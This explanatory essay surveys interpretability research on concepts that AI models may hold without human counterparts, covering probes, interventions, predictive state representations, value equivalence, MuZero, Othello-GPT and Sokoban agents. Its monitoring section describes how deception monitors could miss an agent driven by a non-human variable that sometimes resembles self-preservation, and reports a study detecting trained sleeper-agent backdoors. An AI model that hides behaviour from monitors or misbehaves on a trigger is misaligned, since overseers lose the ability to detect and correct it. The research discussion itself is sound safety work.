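# Interpreting AI models whose internal concepts are not human categories

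## What does it mean for an AI model to have concepts that people lack?

Interpretability is the study of how trained AI models work internally. Researchers usually start with a human concept, such as sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and look for something in the model that corresponds to it. This has worked fairly well. But engineers choose a neural network's data and training procedure, not its concepts. Training keeps whatever internal distinctions help the network predict or act. Many of these will match human categories, especially in language models, which learn from text that people wrote, but there is no guarantee that all of them will.

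A concept here means a distinction that a system reliably tracks and uses, whether or not anyone has a word for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, similarly defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts and need not have a natural human description. A model-native concept is one that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept of their own.

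An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or system uses to model the world. A light sensor that switches on above a certain brightness has an ontology with only one distinction. Human ontologies are vast and differ slightly from one another, as do human vocabularies. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) gives the example of Russian, whose speakers must choose between one word for lighter blue and another for darker blue. English speakers see the difference without the two words, so a missing word is weak evidence of a missing concept.

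### Activations and representations

A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms the numbers in stages, called layers. Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that works on text in small pieces called tokens. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and each layer adds two updates to the list. An attention step brings in information from other tokens. Then a step called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list on its own. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer takes the lists h and computes

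h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The list of numbers at any one point in this process is an activation.

Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can read every activation exactly, but it is hard to know what the numbers stand for. Single numbers are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several things that seem unrelated, as Barez and colleagues explain. So researchers look for patterns across many numbers, most often a direction, which is a set of increases and decreases in fixed proportions that can be present more or less strongly. A feature is a direction or other pattern that some method picks out as a single item.

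For a pattern to represent something, it has to do more than correlate with it, since almost everything inside a network correlates with something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are jointly enough for an internal state R to represent a thing z. R must carry information about z, in the technical sense that

I(R, z) = entropy(R) − entropy(R | z)

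is greater than zero, where entropy measures how uncertain one should be about R, and the last term is the uncertainty left over once one knows z. The system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable behaviour related to z that holds up under small changes in conditions. And R must play a causal role in producing that behaviour. Yetman's illustration is a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and also about which inks the printing factory had in stock. Someone who navigates by it does nothing that depends on the ink, so for that person the map represents the streets only.

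*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives a similar but shorter test. The relevant part of the model must become active when the concept applies, and removing or altering that part must remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions. Neither test requires that a person be able to name what is represented, so it is coherent to talk about a model having a concept that people lack.

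### What a probe shows and what an intervention shows

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a labelled property from a model's activations. In Yetman's example, a translation network takes in English or French sentences. Researchers record its activations on many sentences, label each recording with the language, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe predicts the language accurately, the activations carry information about it.

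A probe may recover a property that the network doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this by altering a training task so that a chosen linguistic property could not help the model perform it. Probes recovered the property anyway. A probe can also detect something other than the property it was trained to find. Yetman discusses a case in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. They had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the training set but not elsewhere.

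An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, which researchers make to see what happens to the output. One common version deletes a direction w from an activation h:

h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

If the model then gets worse at the relevant task but not at others, the direction had a causal role. Researchers can also strengthen a feature. When a team at Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its original value, the company's model Claude brought up the bridge where it otherwise would not have and described itself as the bridge.

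A successful probe is evidence of correlation, and a successful intervention is evidence of causation. Failures are harder to interpret. A probe may be too simple to extract information that is there, and a deletion may change nothing because the network can reach the same answer another way. Yetman compares this to a house that catches fire from the stove and from lightning at once. Preventing only one of the fires would not have saved the house.

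### Three claims that sound alike

If a researcher finds a pattern that passes these tests but doesn't know what it is for, this could mean at least three things.

A concept that people seem to lack could be a familiar one in an unfamiliar encoding. Engels and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle in activation space and use that circle for arithmetic with days, where counting wraps round from Sunday to Monday. A researcher who expected a separate direction for each day might find this baffling at first, even though the concept is just the week.

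An AI model may have a concept that people lack but could learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted patterns containing information absent from human games, then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. In one position, most players would capture on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the queenside. After studying such examples, the grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves. The sample was small, but one person learning a concept is enough to show that people can learn it.

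A model might also have a concept that people could not hold at all, however long they studied. Nobody has a confirmed example, but Pierucci and colleagues offer a hypothetical one: a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, a late branch that alters a program's result, and a picture in which the apparent subject turns out to be background. A person would say that all of these overturn an expectation, but that phrase might only roughly describe a more exact relation that the model uses to group them. Even then, people might only need more examples to learn the relation, and it is hard to say what observation would rule that out.

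Most disputes about alien concepts confuse these claims, partly because the same finding can fit all three. The networks in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors cannot do better than chance. Everyone has the concept of sex, but doctors lack whatever the networks pick up in the image. It might be an odd combination of familiar measurements, a visual pattern doctors could train themselves to see, or something stranger. We cannot determine which from the networks' accuracy.

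Freiesleben discusses images that fool a classifier, such as a panda that it labels a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to notice. One influential explanation is that classifiers respond to fine textures that people do not use, but that do predict the right answer in ordinary photographs. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that networks learn non-human concepts as well as human ones, and speculates that the useful concepts people don't use outnumber the ones they do. Freiesleben leaves open whether people could in principle understand the non-human concepts, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) still lists the question as open.

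*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words for machine concepts. The proposal concerns concepts that people can learn and would like to refer to concisely. Hewitt and colleagues therefore largely grant the natural objection that existing language can already describe anything, if at length. That objection would be a good reply to someone who thinks machine concepts are beyond human understanding, which is a different claim.

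### The sets M, H and X

Pierucci and colleagues give the clearest formal statement of the problem. Let M be the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. Let H be the subset of M that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. Refusal, location and sentiment would typically be in H. The remainder is

X = M ∖ H

that is, everything in M that is not in H. The authors call its members xeno-representations, which is another name for model-native concepts. Human concepts that the model does not represent fall outside the scheme altogether.

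This scheme differs a little from an older picture by Been Kim, which Schut and colleagues and Hewitt and colleagues both reuse. In Kim's picture, H is everything people know, and it only partly overlaps with M. The machine-only region is the same in both, but the newer scheme leaves out the human-only region, which contains the concepts that people have and the model lacks.

The definition sets a fairly demanding standard for membership in M. Mathematically, any collection of internal states counts as a property, but almost all such collections are arbitrary. A distinction belongs in M only if something in the model tracks it across contexts and the model's computation depends on it. The cardinality argument, that possible distinctions outnumber finite descriptions, therefore cannot show by itself that X has any members. The paper accepts that whether it does is an empirical question, and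 argues that current methods mostly search inside H.

The definition also depends heavily on the word "adequately". Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts people and models appear to share will differ on inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit named by OpenAI researchers, whose activity correlated reasonably well with human judgements of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it differs systematically from the human concept. X could therefore include most of M or almost nothing, depending on how strictly "adequately" is read. X also changes over time. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago. By this standard, an AlphaZero idea leaves X once a grandmaster has mastered it and can discuss it. X therefore contains both the concepts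 people have yet to learn and any they never could, and the definition does not distinguish between them.

### Finding a concept without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues also distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, detect it repeatedly, and change it with stable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms which distinction it encodes. Biologists, for example, have described the rhythm and ornament of sperm whale calls well, but they still can't interpret much of what the calls communicate.

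Something can be strange and still be interpretable. For example, a feature that makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a" would be bizarre, but this description of it is complete.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that what an interpreter can discover is limited by the interactions available. Someone learning an unknown language might hear a word in situations where it could mean low temperature, discomfort or a metaphor, and would need new situations to narrow down the meaning. Likewise, a set of experiments on a model cannot rule out any hypothesis that fits all the results.

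A nameless concept is a different problem from ordinary opacity. A model is opaque in the ordinary way when nobody has worked out which part of it produces some behaviour. Better tools and more time can fix that, and the answer may be mundane, for instance that the behaviour depends on whether the user sounds like a child. With a model-native concept, researchers may know where the pattern is, when it is active and what it does, and still be unable to say what it is about. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that this could persist even if researchers had complete access to the model and the model sincerely tried to report everything relevant. The model could list which inputs activate the pattern and which other patterns lie close to it, but the list might still not translate the concept into human terms. Whether such a list would amount to a kind of understanding is a separate question.

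### Why this matters for monitoring

Safety researchers test and monitor models for categories that people have defined in advance, such as deception, harmful intent and power-seeking. These categories may describe a model's behaviour well without matching whatever produces it. Pierucci and colleagues imagine an agent whose actions depend on a single internal variable that combines oversight, uncertainty, available tools and task progress in a way that has no counterpart in human psychology. Its behaviour might sometimes look like self-preservation and sometimes like ordinary diligence. A monitor for deception would catch this agent only where the variable happened to match the examples of deception in the monitor's training data. The truth probes that failed on negated statements show how such a match can break down.

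There is some evidence that a question in ordinary human terms can expose behaviour that a model otherwise conceals. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024, and then to misbehave. MacDiarmid's team built a detector from simple contrasts, such as yes versus no answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using examples of the trigger or the misbehaviour. The detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. But people had planted this behaviour and could describe it plainly from the start. The result is much weaker evidence that such questions would expose behaviour that depends on a distinction nobody has thought of.

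Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability research concerns concepts people can readily understand, and they call the study of other concepts underexplored. Their own terminology has the same focus, because they reserve the word "feature" for representations that correspond to human-interpretable concepts, even though they allow that a concept may have no human description.

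## Why would a system model the world in terms of its own actions and observations?

An agent, in the technical sense, is a system that acts, receives an observation and then acts again. A robot's actions might be commands to its motors, and its observations might be camera images. An agent that has to learn about the world from scratch has nothing to go on except the record of this loop:

a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃, o₃, …

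Here each a is an action and each o is the observation that followed it. The record has no entries for objects, places or people. A designer can build such categories in, and an agent may well arrive at something like them by itself, because they explain the record so well. But it could also organise its model around the actions and observations themselves, predicting what it will observe if it takes a given action.

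### Knowledge as prediction

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped pioneer reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a numerical reward), has argued for organising knowledge this way since about 2000. He makes the argument in a series of short essays, including *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (Sutton, 2001). *Subjective Knowledge* proposes that all knowledge should ultimately be in terms of an individual's own sensations and actions, which have no necessary relationship to anyone else's. In another essay, Sutton describes the mind as sitting behind an interface of buttons it can press and lights it can see. The physical world is then a hypothesis that explains how the lights respond to the buttons, and Sutton thinks it is the best hypothesis we have. But a mind with different buttons and lights would have different data to explain.

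For Sutton, a typical piece of knowledge is a conditional prediction with three parts: the state in which the agent makes it, a way of behaving, and an event that settles it. For example, if you go to the street corner and wait, a bus will come within an hour. Sutton suggests that predictions like this are what philosophers call concepts. A robot's concept of a chair could then be roughly "thing I can succeed in sitting on". This would overlap with the human concept but include some boulders and leave out the chairs in a doll's house.

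The main advantage is that an agent can check its predictions by itself. It behaves in the way the prediction specifies, waits for the event and compares the result with the prediction. A machine can't check a database entry such as "birds have wings" this way, so people have to keep the database correct. Sutton thinks this limits such systems to what people can monitor and understand.

Some knowledge is hard to state this way. For example, it is unclear which sensations, following which actions, would amount to Springfield being the capital of Illinois. Sutton conceded that the programme might be impossible but thought it worth trying. Sutton and Tanner (2004) developed a way of learning predictions that they hoped would help to represent world knowledge "in entirely predictive, grounded terms". *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) describes a growing body of such work under the name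 "predictive knowledge".

These essays are proposals for how to build AI, so they are little evidence of what existing networks contain. But they help show how an agent could have a useful, testable concept that was never meant to match a human one.

### Two rooms and a lamp

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) formalized part of this idea. The usual way to model a world that an agent cannot fully see is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The modeller assumes a list of hidden states, such as which room the agent is in, and the probabilities of moving between them and of seeing each observation. The agent then keeps a running probability for every hidden state.

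Littman and colleagues replaced the hidden states with tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations, in order, if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation (PSR) is a list of predictions for a few tests, from which the prediction for every other test can be calculated.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to start in room A or room B and never changes rooms. Each room has a lamp, and whenever the agent looks, it sees light with probability 0.9 in room A and 0.2 in room B. An observer who knew all this would track b, the probability that the agent is in room A. The agent stores only p, its probability of seeing light the next time it looks. It starts with p at 0.55 and updates p after each look.

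After light: p becomes 1.1 − 0.18/p

After no light: p becomes 0.2 + 0.1(p − 0.2)/(1 − p)

| Seen so far | Observer's b | Agent's p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Light | 0.818 | 0.773 |
| Light, light | 0.953 | 0.867 |
| Light, light, no light | 0.717 | 0.702 |
| No light | 0.111 | 0.278 |

The observer predicts the next look by calculating 0.9b + 0.2(1 − b), which always equals p. The agent therefore predicts exactly as well as the observer, even though its memory contains no reference to a room.

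An agent with enough experience of such lamps could fit the update rule's two numbers, 1.1 and 0.18, without ever considering rooms. The numbers come from the two rooms' chances of light, since 1.1 is 0.9 + 0.2 and 0.18 is 0.9 × 0.2, but they can also be found from observations alone. Whatever the agent has seen so far, its chance of seeing light on both of the next two looks is 1.1p − 0.18, where p is its chance of seeing light on the first. Dividing by p gives the rule.

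An outside observer might still work out that there were two kinds of place. A long run of light moves p towards 0.9, a long run of darkness moves it towards 0.2, and p has no other resting points. So the way the memory changes reflects the rooms, even though no part of the memory represents a room.

### Why a PSR needs no hidden variables

In the simplest kind of PSR, the predictions for a few core tests fix every other prediction by a weighted sum. Write p(h) for the list of core predictions after history h, and m_t for a fixed list of weights belonging to test t. Then

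P(t | h) = p(h) · m_t

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. When the agent takes action a and observes o, it updates its prediction for each core test q by

P(q | h, a, o) = (p(h) · m_aoq) / (p(h) · m_ao)

The top line is the probability that o follows a and that q then succeeds, and the bottom line is the probability that o follows a. The lamp agent's core tests are "look and see light" and "look and see no light", with predictions p and 1 − p. For two lights in a row, the weights are 0.92 and −0.18, since

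0.92p − 0.18(1 − p) = 1.1p − 0.18

A negative weight can't be the probability of moving from one place to another. The weights only have to give the right predictions for observable events.

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes an infinite table with a row for every history, a column for every test, and the corresponding prediction in each cell. Some columns are redundant because they are weighted sums of others. The number of core tests an agent needs is the number of columns left after removing all the redundant ones, and any set of that many independent columns will work. Two agents could therefore use different core tests and still make identical predictions.

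Littman and colleagues proved that a linear PSR can describe any environment that a finite POMDP can, using no more tests than the smallest such POMDP has hidden states. Singh and colleagues cite a counterexample to the converse, a system that a PSR can describe with three core tests but that no finite hidden-state model can reproduce. They attribute the difference to the PSR's negative weights.

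Another example in the original paper has five positions in a line. A "float" action moves the agent one step left or right at random, and a "reset" action sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes a 1 if it resets when it is already at that end, and a 0 otherwise. The chance of getting a 1 from a reset is 1 just after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it eventually falls to 0.2. A record of the last few events is not always enough to calculate this chance, because the last reset may be further back. Keeping track of two predictions is enough, namely the chance of a 1 from resetting now and the chance of a 1 from resetting after one more float. Updating only these two takes a more complicated rule than the one above, and the linear version uses five tests, the same as the number of positions.

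These theorems are about what an agent could store. They don't show that training produces a PSR, and Littman and colleagues mostly left how to learn one to future work. A network might learn the rooms, the predictions or a mixture of both.

### The same information in other encodings

There is a more general reason why good predictions don't guarantee human concepts. Suppose an agent's state is x, it updates the state with a rule U, and it makes predictions with a rule F. Take any one-to-one re-encoding φ, which turns each possible x into a different y. An agent that stores y instead can use the rules

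new y = φ(U(φ⁻¹(y), a, o))

prediction = F(φ⁻¹(y), a)

and will make the same predictions as the first agent forever. No test of predictive accuracy can tell them apart.

Instead of p, the lamp agent could store p cubed, or b, since b = (p − 0.2)/0.7. It could also store the logarithm of the odds that it is in room A, ln(b/(1 − b)), which is very easy to update because the agent only has to add 1.504 after light and subtract 2.079 after no light. The agent would predict equally well with any of these, though we might find the probability of being in room A the most natural.

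Training makes some encodings more likely than others, because a network has a limited number of layers and some calculations are easier for it. It might end up using the logarithm, which needs only addition. But an encoding that is easy for a network to use need not be easy for a person to read.

The argument supports only the claim that models may encode familiar quantities in unfamiliar ways. A one-to-one re-encoding keeps every distinction in the original, so anyone who finds the inverse φ⁻¹ can recover the familiar quantity. The circle that language models use to represent days of the week is an example. If models have concepts that people lack altogether, some other pressure must produce them.

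### Models that only have to get values right

Reinforcement learning can supply such a pressure, because an agent trained for reward may have no use for a complete model of its world. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many planning methods calculate values by repeatedly applying a Bellman operator, which adds the reward expected now to the discounted value of what comes next:

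(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and set of functions, if the Bellman operator gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. Each function v assigns a number to each state. For a given policy and function v, the Bellman operator assigns to each state s the expected value of r + γv(S′), where r is the reward for the action the policy selects in s, γ is the discount, and S′ is the next state.

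A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong about everything except value. Suppose that opening a door leads to a kitchen worth 10 with probability 0.4 and to an empty hall worth 0 with probability 0.6, for an average of 4. A model in which the door always leads to a cellar worth 4 gives opening the door the same value, if the immediate reward is the same, even though the door never leads to a cellar.

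Adding more functions rules out such models. A function that scored 1 for the cellar and 0 for everywhere else would rule out this one. With enough policies and functions, the only model left is the true one, assuming it was among the candidates. But an agent doesn't need the true model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model gives each policy its correct value. Many models usually meet this requirement even for all policies at once, and planning with any of them gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment. If part of the state has no effect on value, such as the background of an image, the model can get that part completely wrong.

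A value-equivalent model can go further than re-encoding by merging states that people distinguish. The model then doesn't contain the distinction, so no translation can recover it. Each remaining group would consist of situations that are alike for the agent's purposes, and people may never have had a reason to group them that way.

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, trains in a way that permits all this. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three connected networks:

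s⁰ = h(past observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

πᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The first network turns the board or screen into a hidden state s⁰. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action and produces a reward and the next hidden state. The third produces a suggested policy and a value. During training, the program imagines five steps ahead, using actions it actually took, and adjusts all three networks to reduce errors in reward, policy and value. Another term in the training loss keeps the networks' weights small, but no term compares a hidden state with the board. The designers say the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

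Without being told the rules, MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record for average scores across 57 Atari games. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces an upper limit on how far its model is from proper value equivalence.

The model also depends on how MuZero plays. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that the model generalises poorly to policies it has not seen, but that the search limits the effect of this by favouring actions for which the model is more accurate. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) also trained the model to reconstruct its observations, which made it more faithful to the environment but did not fundamentally change what planning contributed.

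MuZero's training objective allows it to discard information about the board, but we can't tell from the objective whether it does. In chess, it may be hard to predict the winner without keeping track of most of the pieces. Finding out what MuZero kept requires experiments on the trained networks.

### What a capable agent has to know

All this might suggest that an agent could do well with hardly any model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that it could not if it has to pursue a wide enough range of long-term goals. They assume a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. The agent sees the state fully. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices alone then determine an estimate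 P̂ of the true probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. If the true probability of a transition is 0.3, the estimate will be within 0.07 of it.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to find out how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. We give the agent a goal it can meet either by turning left first and then having the door open at most k times in 20 pushes, or by turning right first and then having it open more than k times. An ideal agent chooses the option more likely to succeed. If the door opens 30% of the time, the agent turns right for every k up to 5 and left from 6 onwards. We can estimate how often the door opens from the k at which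 the agent switches, which here gives 6 out of 20, or 30%.

Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The method depends on agents having long-term goals. The same paper proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

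This result counts against strange ontologies less than the paper's title might suggest, because the method recovers probabilities of moving between states of the environment that the questioner has already defined. In the example, we chose the words "door" and "open". Richens and colleagues say they aim to show that the agent has learned the real dynamics, not to recover the "subjective world model" from which it generates its actions. They add that the same method recovers that model if one assumes the agent acts consistently with it. Even then, the goals would be about states that the questioner had chosen.

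The theorem therefore shows that a capable agent's policy contains enough information to answer certain questions in human terms, but not that the agent represents anything in those terms. Similarly, we can get the probability of being in room A from the lamp agent's p, but only if we already have the idea of the two rooms.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. Even if every state looks identical, an agent that does well enough on the goals must have information about how the hidden states behave. This is because the goals are about those states, so the agent could achieve one without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the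 underlying world. The lamp agent is in that position because it only has to predict light.

### Agents that learn from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton predict that AI will move further from human concepts. They argue that imitating human data cannot take AI far beyond human ability in many fields, and that agents will increasingly learn from the results of their own actions. Such an agent would get its rewards from measurements like exam results or carbon dioxide levels, rather than from a human judge who rates its answers in advance.

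Silver and Sutton expect an agent's reasoning to change too. They think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best possible medium for general computation, and they expect agents to find more efficient ones, perhaps using continuous quantities instead of words. They also argue that human ways of thinking contain mistakes. An AI trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same. An agent could plan with a world model that predicts the consequences of its own actions, such as how a user's heart rate and sleep would change if it recommended a gym.

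"Welcome to the Era of Experience" offers fairly thin evidence for non-human reasoning. Its main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more. The paper describes AlphaProof's approach as quite different from that of human mathematicians. But AlphaProof works in a formal proof language that people designed, so it may just be using familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. AlphaZero's self-taught chess is a better example, though grandmasters could learn some of its ideas.

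The blogger Gerard Sans, in *Entry #3*, accuses the essay of dismissing serious technical problems and relying on speculative terminology. In a 2025 interview with Sutton, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that imitating people gives a model reasonable first attempts at a problem, and that it can then learn from experience which ones work. Sutton disagreed, saying that a prior has to be the basis for actual knowledge and that imitation does not provide any. He has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

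This matters for interpretability because the two routes could lead to different concepts. If Patel is right, an agent could begin with mostly human categories and modify them as it learned. The kind of agent Sutton wants would have less reason to start from human categories, though it might still learn those that describe the world well.

### Language models observe what people write

A language model also acts and observes, but most of what it observes in training is text that people wrote. Silver and Sutton call the exchange of text with a user "human-privileged", in contrast to the sensors and muscles through which an animal interacts with everything, including other animals. They see this as a limitation, but it helps anyone trying to understand the model.

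Predicting human text pushes a model to keep distinctions that people draw, including ones that a model trained only for reward could drop. Suppose the agent in the lamp example also reads a note after each look, written by someone who knows which room it is in, and has to predict the note's text. "Read the note and see the letter A" is now one of its tests, and the prediction for that test is the probability that the agent is in room A. Before, the agent could ignore which room it was in, but now it has to keep track because the notes it observes depend on the room. If the writer also mentions the wallpaper, the agent has to model the wallpaper too, although it makes no difference to the lamp. Some researchers hypothesise more broadly that capable models converge on similar concepts whatever data they learn from.

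This is probably the best general reason to expect language models to have many human concepts. But a model may store those concepts in unfamiliar forms, because the re-encoding argument still applies. Text also contains patterns that its writers did not intend and could not describe. A few sentences may contain clues about where the writer grew up, how hurried the writer was and what the writer had just been reading. The summary of these clues that is most useful for predicting the next word may not correspond to any trait we have a name for.

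Language models no longer learn only from human text. Silver and Sutton note that models trained to write code increasingly learn by running it and observing what happens, and that newer agents operate computers directly. After acting, such an agent often observes an error message or a changed screen. These observations are still partly in human terms because people designed the software, but how a program behaves when it runs does not depend on how anyone would describe it.

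## What have researchers found inside trained game players and sequence predictors?

Games and artificial sequences are good places to look for unfamiliar representations because researchers know the true state of the game or sequence at every step and can compare it with what the activations contain.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board. One player has black discs and the other has white, and they take turns placing one. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

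Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no information about the board, the rules or the players' colours. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

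The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which compute only weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares, only slightly better than similar probes on an untrained network. Probes with an extra, nonlinear layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form.

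Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried different labels on the same model. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their results for the best layer were:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
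| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

In hindsight, it makes sense for the model to encode discs as "mine" and "yours", because it has to predict legal moves for black and white in turn. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's, so the model can use the same rule on every turn. If it encoded discs as black and white, it would need two versions of the rule, or some way of swapping the colours first.

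These labels are also easy for a transformer to compute. Players normally alternate, so every second move in the list belongs to the player whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads, which are parts of the attention step, drew on only one player's moves at a time, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changed. The model can therefore label a disc "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next without overwriting a stored board.

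A little algebra shows why linear probes for black and white did badly. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The colour of a disc is then

c = s × m

where +1 means black. Suppose a linear probe reads s and m, and reports black whenever w₁s + w₂m + k is positive. A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn, so the probe needs both

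w₁ + w₂ + k > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + k > 0

Adding these gives k > 0. The two cases with a white disc similarly give k < 0, so no weights will work. A nonlinear probe can multiply s by m, so the successful probes in the original study were probably converting "mine" into "black" themselves. Probing for colours had made the model look more obscure than it was, a danger Nanda and colleagues call "projecting our preconceptions".

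Even the 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that doesn't use Othello-GPT can do better. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained one on who had placed each disc, without computing which discs had since changed colour. It got 80% of squares right, while a linear black/white probe on Othello-GPT's activations got 74%. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead, the classifier got 81% and the linear probe 99%.

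The model also uses this representation. Nanda and colleagues changed an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout, with similar features. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls the mine/yours view of the board "egocentric", which fits the idea that a system may represent the world relative to whoever is acting in it. But "my disc" is an ordinary human concept, so Othello-GPT encodes a familiar concept in a way that researchers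 did not expect.

### Plans in Sokoban

Othello-GPT learned from move lists, whereas the argument from value equivalence concerns agents trained for reward. MuZero would be the obvious such agent to examine, but the study of it by He doesn't show what its hidden states stand for. There is more detailed evidence about agents that play Sokoban.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a type of network called a DRC, whose activations form a grid that lines up with the board. The network learns from reward alone and has no separate model of the game to plan with.

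For each square, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen. The board alone does not determine these facts, because they depend on the agent's future behaviour. The probes used only the activations at the square in question, but they did far better than probes that used the board directly. Together, their predictions traced routes for the agent and the boxes. These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

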